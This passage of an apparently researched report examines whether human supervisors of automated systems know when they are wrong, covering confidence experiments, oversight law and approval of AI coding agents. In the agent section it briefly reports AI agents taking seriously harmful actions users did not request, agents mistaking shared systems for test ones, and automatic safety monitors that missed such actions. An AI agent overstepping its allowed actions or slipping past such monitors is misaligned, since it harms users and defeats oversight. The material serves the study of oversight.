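| Changes detected | 76% | 76% |
| Unchanged displays recognized | 82% | 82% |
| Average confidence when there was a change | 83% | 83% |
| Average confidence when there was none | 78% | 78% |
| d′ (ability to detect changes) | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| Meta-d′ (evidence reflected in confidence) | 1.48 | 1.55 |

Participants missed about a quarter of the changes, but they weren't clearly overconfident. Weighting the trials by how common changes were gives a gap between confidence and accuracy of about −1 point when changes were rare and +4 when they were common. Meta-d′ was about 80% of d′, so the confidence ratings reflected most of the evidence behind the decisions. In the study of real and computer-generated faces, the figure was only 10% to 15%. In a second experiment, participants' confidence was also well calibrated, whether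 the researchers limited the viewing time or participants chose it themselves to reach a target score.

An incomplete picture does not always make people overconfident. McAnally and colleagues recorded both confidence and accuracy, so their study is the most direct evidence here on whether people know what they have missed. But they did not vary danger, and their participants had nothing at stake and no task except watching for changes.

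The result may also depend on what people are looking at. Earlier studies found that people greatly overestimate how well they would notice changes in natural scenes ("change blindness blindness"). McAnally and colleagues suggest that people feel they see everything in a natural scene, whereas memorizing abstract symbols takes effort, which makes them doubt themselves. Street video is much more like a natural scene than like eight symbols. Experienced staff may also find the display easier to read than novices do, and so might feel surer without noticing more. Both possibilities would make remote workers more overconfident than the people in this experiment, but it is unclear from these results by how much.

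Based on the detection rates in the table, participants who reported no change were wrong about 9% of the time when changes were rare and about 47% of the time when changes were common, although people were equally good at spotting changes in both conditions. The researchers did not tell participants how common changes were, and average confidence hardly differed between the two conditions.

A remote worker faces a similar problem. Most buses that a driver passes are not picking up children. But a driverless car has already filtered out the obvious cases before it stops and requests help with a bus, so active signals may be far more common among these requests than on the road in general. A worker who relies on their experience as a driver would then be too quick to answer "No" when asked whether a bus's signals are active.

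### Easy requests and the occasional hard one

Many requests are probably easy, because cars also ask about things they could handle alone. Suppose an agent gets 950 easy requests and 50 hard ones, and answers 99.9% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones correctly. The agent is right about 99% of the time overall. An agent who cannot tell easy requests from hard ones could reasonably feel 99% sure every time, but would be 19 points overconfident on the hard requests, where help matters most.

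Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. An average correctness score would hide weak performance on the hard requests. Rewarding speed could also discourage agents from double-checking their answers, though Waymo does not say how much weight it gives to handling time.

Tiredness could be hard to detect in the same way. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks, and May Mobility asks its staff before each shift whether they are well rested. The sonar operators maintained their score through a night without sleep but became more confident in their false alarms, though a 12-hour shift is much less extreme.

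Driverless car companies are unusually well placed to measure how the confidence and accuracy of their remote staff change with danger. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, including those in which nothing went wrong, so its records avoid the main weakness of accident reports. If agents also rated their confidence in a random sample of answers, and reviewers later scored those answers from the recordings, a few weeks of work could yield far more decisions at each level of danger than the seven in the drone experiment. Reviewers could also sort the requests by the harm a wrong answer might have caused, and compare equally hard questions at different levels of danger, such as those about a blocked driveway and a stopped school bus.

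## Attempts to bring supervisors' confidence into line with their accuracy

Employers could train supervisors who are too sure of dangerous decisions, give them a partner, or have the machine display its confidence and the reasons for it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with students and paid online participants doing short tasks. Some remedies are designed to lower ratings that are too high overall (a calibration problem), and others to help people notice which of their decisions are weak (a resolution problem). Still others are designed to limit the harm that people's confidence does without changing the confidence itself.

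### Feedback training in the naval simulator

Adams-White gave 30 novices a short slide presentation on how confidence should relate to accuracy, with an example from another field. The novices then did a practice run, and the researcher told them which answers were right and discussed whether their confidence ratings had reflected this. After this training, they made the usual 30 air-defence decisions. Adams-White compared them with 30 untrained people picked at random from the first naval experiment in the thesis.

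| Criticality | Correlation, untrained | Correlation, trained | Overconfidence gap, untrained | Overconfidence gap, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.03 | 0.05 | 41 points | 46 points |
| Medium | −0.01 | 0.09 | 24 points | 23 points |
| High | 0.01 | 0.19 | 26 points | 35 points |

Averaged over the three levels, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.01 without training and 0.11 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The trained and untrained groups both got about 13.2 of the 30 decisions right.

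The training did not lower people's confidence in their wrong answers. That confidence averaged 78% with training and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Average confidence in right answers was 80% with training and 74% without. The trained group separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better because they were more confident than the untrained group when they were right, but this did not reduce their overconfidence. Over all 30 decisions, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 35 points, compared with 30 points for the untrained group.

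The gain in resolution was also small. At high criticality, a trained person who made one right and one wrong decision would be more confident in the right one about 61% of the time, compared with about 51% for an untrained person.

Some of this gain may come from the choice of comparison group. Adams-White ran the training at the middle level of task load because resolution had been worst there in the earlier experiments. Part of that low score was probably due to chance, so a new group would have tended to do better even without training. If the trained group is instead compared with the 60 novices in the 2018 naval paper, whose correlation averaged 0.03 over the three levels, its advantage shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08.

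The effect of training did not differ significantly between levels of criticality. At high criticality, the correlation between confidence and accuracy improved most, but the overconfidence gap was 9 points wider with training than without. With 30 people in each group, both patterns could be due to chance. The training was cheap, and people who received it did not report a higher workload.

### Opposing reasons, bets and feedback

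Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways of correcting people's confidence. They asked 241 Americans to guess from a short profile, with details such as age, education and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After ten cases to get used to the task, everyone did 20 more and rated their confidence in each from 50% to 100%. One group did them without any help, and the others used one of these methods:

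- Opposing reasons: before rating their confidence, people wrote down which details favoured the other answer, and the most likely reason if their own answer was wrong.
- Betting: people started with 200 coins, worth a dollar, and could bet up to ten of them on each answer. They won the amount they bet if they were right and lost it if they were wrong.
- Feedback: before the 20 scored cases, people did 20 extra ones. After each they saw the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart of how often they had been right at each level of confidence.

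Opposing reasons, betting and feedback all made people significantly more accurate than the group without help. Opposing reasons and feedback also reduced expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Betting did not significantly reduce this error.

Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins may not have bothered people enough, since the largest bet was worth five cents. The betting rule also gave people no reason to vary their bets with their level of confidence. With probability p of being right, a bet of b coins wins b × (2p − 1) coins on average. People therefore earn the most on average by betting all ten coins whenever p is above 50%, whether they are 55% or 95% sure. The payment rule that Lebreton and colleagues used in their euro experiments is better suited to this purpose, because people earn the most by reporting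 how likely they really think they are to be right.

The reason feedback worked is less clear. The feedback group saw the right answers to 20 more cases than the other groups, so they had more practice guessing incomes. If people are overconfident, becoming more accurate narrows the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about their own confidence. Giving another group the same 20 answers without comments on their confidence would show which part of the feedback mattered.

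The measure is also unreliable with only 20 decisions. Suppose two people are perfectly calibrated, but one rates every decision at 75% and the other spreads the ratings evenly over five levels from 55% to 95%. By chance, the first person's measured calibration error would average about 8 points and the second's about 16. A remedy that only made each person's ratings less varied could therefore appear to improve their calibration.

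People found writing down opposing reasons more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. Ma and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes decisions that don't have to be quick. It might have helped the team that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car around Kabul for eight hours and never found out whose office he was visiting, but the Watchkeeper crew could not have used it because they had only about six seconds.

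People who received no help were worse calibrated than those in the opposing-reasons and feedback groups, but they judged their own confidence to be more appropriate than the other two groups judged theirs. The supervisors who most need this kind of training may therefore be the least likely to ask for it.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether feedback also improves decisions made with an AI adviser. Another 117 people did the same task, first answering alone and then seeing the answer and confidence of a simple statistical model that was right 75% of the time. About half had gone through the feedback session. When these people disagreed with the model, they chose whichever answer had the higher confidence more often than the people without feedback did, and their final answers were more accurate.

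Most of this improvement came before they saw any advice. They were already right 78% of the time on their own, and the model's advice did not significantly raise that figure. They also did no better than the others on the cases where they had first disagreed with the model. Following the more confident side helped when the model's confidence was a good guide, but it led to more errors when the model was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

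### Feedback during the work

Supervisors could also receive feedback throughout their work. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to sort faulty products from good ones by the length of bars on a screen. An alarm also classified each product. It was right 90% of the time for half of the students, which was better than they could do alone, and 70% of the time for the other half, which was worse. All the students received feedback during training, but only half continued to receive it during the 200 scored decisions.

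Wiczorek and Meyer report performance as d′, a measure of the ability to tell faulty products from good ones. The table gives their averages as rough percentages. Confidence and trust are on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Good alarm, feedback | Good alarm, no feedback | Poor alarm, feedback | Poor alarm, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right with the alarm | 89% | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| Confidence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
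| Trust in the alarm | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Students working alone were right about 81% of the time. Without feedback, the good alarm did not significantly improve their accuracy, because they overruled it too often. With feedback, they followed it more and came close to its accuracy. The poor alarm made them slightly less accurate than they were alone, and they did not learn to ignore it even with feedback.

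Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to reduce overconfidence, but it made the students more confident. With the good alarm, the students were also right more often, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. With the poor alarm, their confidence rose a little while their accuracy stayed the same. Each student gave only one confidence rating for the whole block, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helped them recognise individual mistakes.

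The students trusted the poor alarm less than their own judgment but still followed it some of the time, which also counts against the idea that people use a machine only when they trust it more than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer think the students may have seen the alarm as a teammate whose opinion deserved some weight, and may have felt they should contribute something themselves even when the alarm was better. If so, correcting their confidence would not have been enough to correct their decisions.

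Supervisors can get feedback only if someone knows the right answer soon after the decision. A factory can measure its products, and a driverless car company can review recordings, but a drone crew may never learn whom they killed. A short training session may also include no rare hazards, which could lead supervisors to believe that it is always safe to leave the machine alone.

### Letting the more confident person decide

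A team can sometimes make better decisions without improving anyone's confidence, if it uses the ratings its members already give. Psychologists have tested a simple rule for two people, known as maximum confidence slating:

1. Each person chooses an answer and rates their confidence without consulting the other.
2. If they agree, the pair gives that answer.
3. If they disagree, the pair gives the answer of the more confident person.

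Following the more confident of two people works well if both know when they are likely to be wrong. Suppose two operators are each 95% sure of half their decisions and 55% sure of the rest, and are right exactly that often. Each is right 75% of the time alone. If their doubts and mistakes are independent, at least one of them is 95% sure in three-quarters of decisions, and the pair is right in 95% of those. In the remaining quarter, the pair is right 55% of the time. Overall, the pair is right 85% of the time, 10 points more than either alone.

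Suppose one operator always says "90% sure" but is right only 60% of the time, while the other always says "70% sure" and is right 80% of the time. If the pair uses the more confident operator's answer, it always gives the first operator's answer and is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the two disagree in 44% of decisions, and the first operator is right in only 27% of those.

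Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, tried the rule on a task closer to a remote operator's work. Each of the 100 people recruited online completed 100 trials. In each trial, they steered two identical-looking simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each, said which had the shorter control delay, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The difference between the delays shrank after two right answers in a row and grew after a wrong one, which kept the task moderately hard for everyone.

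The participants never met, and the researchers paired them afterwards by matching trials with the same delays. This produced 3,160 pairs from the 80 people kept in the analysis. When the two members disagreed, the more confident answer was right more often than the more accurate member's answer.

The benefit depended on who was in the pair. Nguyen and colleagues grouped people by what they call confidence calibration, but their measure, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, reflects resolution rather than calibration.

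| Pair | Number of pairs | The rule compared with the more accurate member |
|---|---|---|
| Both with good resolution (area above 0.65) | 288 | Reported as better, but with conflicting statistics |
| One good, one poor | 264 | Better |
| Both with poor resolution (area below 0.55) | 242 | Worse |

For pairs with good resolution, Nguyen and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the benefit, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.17. One of the two must be a misprint. The p-values are also generally too low, because the tests treated the pairs as independent although each person belonged to as many as 79 of them.

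The rule also did worse than the more accurate member when the two members' accuracy differed by more than about 8 percentage points. The researchers had excluded people who were right less than 65% of the time and people who gave nearly all their decisions the same rating. A real control room might employ such people, and the rule would then do worse than it did in the study.

Good resolution alone doesn't protect a pair of operators from the failure in the second example. An operator may know exactly which of their decisions are weakest and still rate those a 3, while a more cautious colleague rates their best decisions a 2. Their ratings can be compared only if they mean the same thing for both people. An employer with good records could work out how often each operator was right at each rating, and compare those figures instead.

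In this experiment, nobody's rating affected anyone else. Under the rule, operators who knew that the higher rating wins might start giving higher ratings, especially if they outranked their partner or disliked being overruled.

Finally, the rule selects the answer that is more likely to be right, which is not always the safest action. Suppose a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, so that stepping in is justified once the chance of a hazard exceeds 1%. One operator is 90% sure there is no hazard, and the other is 60% sure there is one. The rule follows the first operator and leaves the machine alone, although even that operator sees a 10% chance of a hazard. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, it is better to let either person trigger the cautious action, as rules that require two people to confirm a decision do.

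### Pairing a person with an AI

A second experiment used the same robots but gave each person a simulated AI partner. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, again analysed 80 people. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence ratings imitated those of earlier human participants with good resolution for 42 people, and those of participants with poor resolution for the other 38. People answered first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence rating, and could change their answer.

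| | AI with good resolution | AI with poor resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to a right one | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| Changed a right answer to a wrong one | 11.0% | 25.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all changes. That can't be correct, because with two robots to choose from, every change is either for the better or for the worse, so the columns would add up to 100%, which they don't. If the figures are instead shares of all disagreements, people changed their minds in about 54% of cases with either AI. With the better AI, most of those changes were improvements, while with the other, changes for the better and for the worse were almost equal in number. On that reading, the AI's ratings affected which advice people took much more than how much they took.

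The researchers also calculated the results of always following the person or the AI, whichever was more confident. When the two disagreed, this rule would have given more right answers than people's own final choices did. The size of the advantage is unclear because the text gives the rule's accuracy with the better AI as 64% in one sentence and 75% two sentences later.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an AI with poor resolution harms the team, because the rule did slightly worse with such an AI than the more accurate partner did alone. The evidence for this is weak, because they report a p-value below 0.001 but their test statistic of 1.15 corresponds to about 0.25. The changes of mind in the table are better evidence that a machine's confidence ratings can mislead people.

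### Showing how sure the machine is

Designers often propose showing supervisors the machine's confidence so they know when to check its advice. Two recent experiments seem to conflict on whether this helps. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with well-matched confidence labels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no overall benefit from showing confidence.

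| | Logic puzzles | Uninhabited vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 184 | 131 |
| Accuracy without advice | About 26%, in a pilot study | 82% to 84%, in practice trials |
| Machine's accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Confidence labels | High, medium or low | "Highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident |
| Effect of the labels | Accuracy up 20 points after matched labels and 2 after mismatched ones | None overall |

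In the puzzle experiment, people chose one of five answers to each of 20 puzzles, saw a simulated AI's answer with a label showing high or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. When the AI was right, most people who had first answered wrong corrected themselves if the label showed high confidence but kept their mistake if it showed low confidence.

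Calibration can't really be judged from a single answer. When a perfectly calibrated machine is 60% confident, it should still be wrong 40% of the time, so no single error shows that it is miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues varied whether the confidence labels tracked which of the AI's answers were right. In the matched cases, the labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which would give an area of 1 under the type 2 ROC curve. In the mismatched cases, the AI's wrong answers always had higher confidence labels than its right ones, for an area of 0. No real machine matches either extreme. The matched and mismatched labels also came with different puzzles, which may explain some of the difference in results.

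The vehicle experiment used more realistic labels. Students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others would detect them. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle, and about half of the students also saw a label giving its confidence. Its recommendations were right 90% of the time when labelled highly confident and 60% of the time when labelled somewhat confident, which gives the labels an area under the ROC curve of 0.70.

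Students used the labels. They accepted right advice 91% of the time when it was labelled "highly confident" and 87% when it was labelled "somewhat confident". They rejected wrong advice 64% of the time when it was labelled "highly confident" and 74% when it was labelled "somewhat confident". The labels therefore made students more willing to agree with the adviser in some missions and less willing in others, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

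The students had little to gain from the labels. The published rates imply that those who saw the labels chose the right vehicle in about 88% of the missions with highly confident advice and 82% of the others. Following every highly confident recommendation would have raised the 88% to 90%, and their accuracy over all missions by only about one percentage point. People in the puzzle experiment were close to guessing, so any hint about when to follow the AI was useful.

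Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with pilots that fits this explanation. Showing a machine's confidence helped the pilots avoid following bad advice about ice on their aircraft. However, the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it, as some pilots did, was a good policy. Confidence displays seem to help most when low-confidence advice is usually wrong, but a well-designed system might rarely give such advice.

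In an earlier experiment with 94 people, Ma and colleagues found that showing people an AI's confidence did not bring their own confidence closer to their accuracy. It made them follow less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

In automation research, transparency means showing people how a machine reached its advice. In the vehicle experiment, every student did 100 missions with little of this information and 100 with a lot. The fuller display showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each measure, which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, and how it had adjusted the scores. When the adviser made a mistake, a condition was missing from the chart or had the wrong value, so an attentive student could see the error.

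| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust in the adviser, out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

More transparency made students faster and more accurate, and made the work feel less demanding. But nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often. Students were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display now showed the adviser's errors. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that people may not examine such displays closely enough, and that more transparency also made students more inclined to agree with the adviser.

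More transparency reduced mistakes from about 17 or 18 per 100 missions to 13 or 14. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, total losses fell by roughly a quarter. If accepting wrong advice is 99 times as bad, the same figures imply that losses fell by only about 4%, and even that depends on a one-point improvement that could be chance. An employer in safety-critical work might therefore see better average performance after installing such a display but be hardly any safer.

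The experiment shows that transparency can improve how people use advice. But it did not measure how confident students were in each choice, so it leaves open whether transparency also brings their confidence into line with their accuracy.

### What happens to the remedies as stakes rise

Only Adams-White tested a remedy at more than one level of stakes, and those levels also differed in difficulty. Ma and colleagues chose a low-risk task so that people's attitudes to risk would interfere less with the results.

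Remedies may work differently when more is at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer mention their 2016 experiment, in which people did more of the work themselves as the risk rose. If supervisors do the same, feedback that teaches them to follow a good alarm in safe conditions may have less effect in dangerous ones. Writing down opposing reasons, such as why an apparent hazard may be harmless, might make a supervisor less sure that stepping in is right, even when a small chance of disaster is reason enough to do so.

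These experiments also can't show whether the remedies correct the errors that matter most at high stakes, such as being 99.5% sure when only 95% is justified. Scales from 1 to 4 or from 0 to 5 are too coarse to record the difference. Ma and colleagues used a percentage scale, but 20 decisions per person are too few to reveal it. A useful test would need thousands of decisions that supervisors feel almost certain about, and would have to count the errors among them before and after the training.

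## What oversight rules ask of the supervisor

Lawmakers, armed forces and software companies have to decide how closely people should supervise machines before better remedies are available. The European Union and the US Defense Department have written rules about it, and developers of AI agents decide for themselves which actions a person has to approve.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rule on human oversight, which requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

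As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

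Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because a supervisor who understands the bias could still approve a wrong recommendation. Article 14 also warns only against relying on a machine too much, although people can rely on it too little. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's factory task lost accuracy because they overruled a good alarm too often.

Being able to stop a system helps only if the supervisor realizes that it needs stopping. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective supervisors have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Knowing enough includes knowing when to act, though it doesn't require certainty. Self-control includes being able to pay attention, which may be impossible if the work is very dull.

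The Act's preamble comes closest to addressing when supervisors should act. It calls for mechanisms that help them decide "if, when and how to intervene", in the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often supervisors are right, or whether they feel less sure when they are wrong.

A regulator could still read the word "effectively" as a demand for evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its supervisor has attended a course. To find out whether the supervisor would press the button at the right time, a tester has to introduce errors deliberately and count how many the supervisor catches.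 Sterz and colleagues report that critics want such evidence before any law relies on human oversight.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, however sure the first person feels. The preamble cites the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason.

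As in the Watchkeeper's control station, a second person adds little if both make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, the pair will confirm only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they make the same mistakes. Separate verification prevents one person from copying the other, but both still look at the same images and know that the machine has proposed a match. Requiring both to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, again independently, the pair will reject 19% of them.

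The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exemption may remove the check where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own and for those that attack only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

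The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "target selection" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. CNAS (2023), a think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant.

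The phrase does not require a person to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. The human judgment may therefore consist of deciding when and where to activate the weapon. The commander's confidence in that decision would be well calibrated only if it accounted for everything the weapon might meet afterwards, which is much harder to judge than one aircraft on a radar screen. Human judgment can also be wrong, as it was throughout the eight hours before the Kabul strike.

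| | Article 14 | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of oversight | In proportion to risk, autonomy and context | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment |
| Relying too much on the machine | Supervisors must be able to remain aware of it | No mention |
| Stopping the machine | Override, and a stop button or similar | Clear procedures to switch functions on and off |
| Evidence about supervisors before use | None specified | For some weapons, a demonstration that training and controls allow human judgment |
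| Evidence that supervisors know when they are wrong | None | None |

The directive comes closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence about the people involved. Before the military can field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that training and controls "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. The armed services must also certify that operators have received suitable training. The directive lists human error among the causes of failure, and the services must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. A good demonstration could therefore measure how often operators are confident but wrong, but the directive does not require this. The "sufficient confidence" it requires is confidence that the weapon will work as expected.

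The senior officials' review does not cover operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. These are among the weapons most like the system in the naval experiments. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The wording may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new text shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

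### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, some of which their users may have to approve. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users could also let it work without asking and interrupt it if they saw a problem. Blockchain News reports figures from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026.

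| | New users | After about 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approved all actions automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which users interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupted more often, but this does not show that they supervised more closely. Many had in effect moved from approving each step to monitoring, so they had to notice problems themselves and interrupt the agent to stop them. A user who approves every step can instead prevent a mistake by refusing permission.

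The figures also don't show that experience caused the change. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting their settings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans may also have little to do with risk, since users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

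In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with an AI agent. The vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which another AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

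Human approval would have added very little to the automatic check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them, so requiring commands to pass both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed and 15% of those it stopped, so the two tended to miss the same dangers.

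The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default for many customers. Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

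Nobody asked the testers how sure they were. Some may have read the dangerous command and felt certain it was safe, while others may have approved it without reading it. Calibration training would not help the second group unless it also made them read, because they never judged whether the command was safe.

### Asking for help when unsure

An employer could reduce the number of approvals by telling supervisors to ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure. How well this rule works depends on the supervisors' resolution, which is how well their confidence distinguishes their correct decisions from their incorrect ones.

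In this example, a supervisor makes 100 dangerous decisions and gets 38 wrong, the error rate at high danger in the drone experiment. The supervisor sends the 30 decisions they are least confident in to a reviewer, who finds every error among them. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, those 30 contain about 11 errors (30 × 0.38), as a random sample would. If the supervisor is less confident in every wrong decision than in any right one, all 30 are errors. The two middle rows of the table use the resolution from the drone experiment and assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong decisions.

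| Resolution | Area under type 2 ROC curve | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 11 | 27 |
| As at high danger in the drone experiment | 0.54 | 13 | 25 |
| As at low danger in the drone experiment | 0.76 | 20 | 18 |
| Perfect | 1 | 30 | 8 |

The rule finds almost twice as many errors as random checks at the resolution people had when danger was low, but only one or two more errors than random checks at the resolution they had when danger was high. A manager who tested the rule on safe decisions could therefore greatly overestimate how many errors it would find in dangerous ones.

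The word "unsure" causes another problem when one mistake is much worse than the other. If a 1% chance of a hazard justifies stepping in, as in the earlier examples, a supervisor who is 97% sure that all is well should step in but probably does not feel unsure.

Designers can apply the same rule to the machine. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. But the standard guarantee is an average over all cases, so a machine that is right on nearly all the easy ones could meet it and still be wrong much more than 5% of the time in dangerous situations.

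### Review triggered by consequence

An employer can instead require a review whenever a mistake would do serious harm, however sure the supervisor feels. In the example, the reviewer would check all 100 decisions and could find all 38 errors. At three minutes per review, this would take five hours, compared with an hour and a half for 30 reviews.

The larger danger is that the reviews become routine. An attentive reviewer who checks 30 decisions at random finds 11 of the 38 errors. A reviewer who checks all 100 has to notice at least 30% of the errors to do as well. At the testers' average rate of 13.6%, the reviewer would find five errors, and at their rate after 50 requests, only two. Reviewers who often found mistakes would probably stay more alert than the testers, who faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But most supervision, like the testers' task, involves long runs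 of harmless decisions.

Reviewing decisions according to their consequences therefore works best when few decisions need review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to sort decisions. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can usually undo the edits. Actions that could do more harm, such as most shell commands, go through an automatic check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

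In an early test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. The experiment with paid testers measured how people respond to a stream of requests, not how well they deliberately check one important change, so it does not contradict this advice. But the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so making reviews rarer may not be enough to make people careful.

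Someone also has to judge the consequences correctly. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a system other people depend on for a test system. A rule based on broad categories, such as any deletion outside the project, is less vulnerable to this error than one that requires the agent or its supervisor to estimate the harm each time. People can also write the categories in advance, when nobody is in a hurry.

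Some decisions leave no time for human review. The Watchkeeper crew had about six seconds, and a driverless car that waits at a junction can block a fire engine. In such cases, designers have to choose the safest automatic response beforehand.

A supervisor who feels unsure about an apparently harmless decision should still be able to ask someone else to review it, because the doubt may reflect something the categories missed. But high confidence should not exempt a dangerous decision from review unless the employer has records showing that supervisors are nearly always right when they feel that sure.

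### The objection from the naval experiments

The naval air-defence experiments seem to weaken the case against relying on confidence. In the 2018 experiment with novices, confidence was no less informative when mistakes would have been more serious. If the drone result came from seven unusual events, asking for help when unsure might work as well in dangerous decisions as in safe ones.

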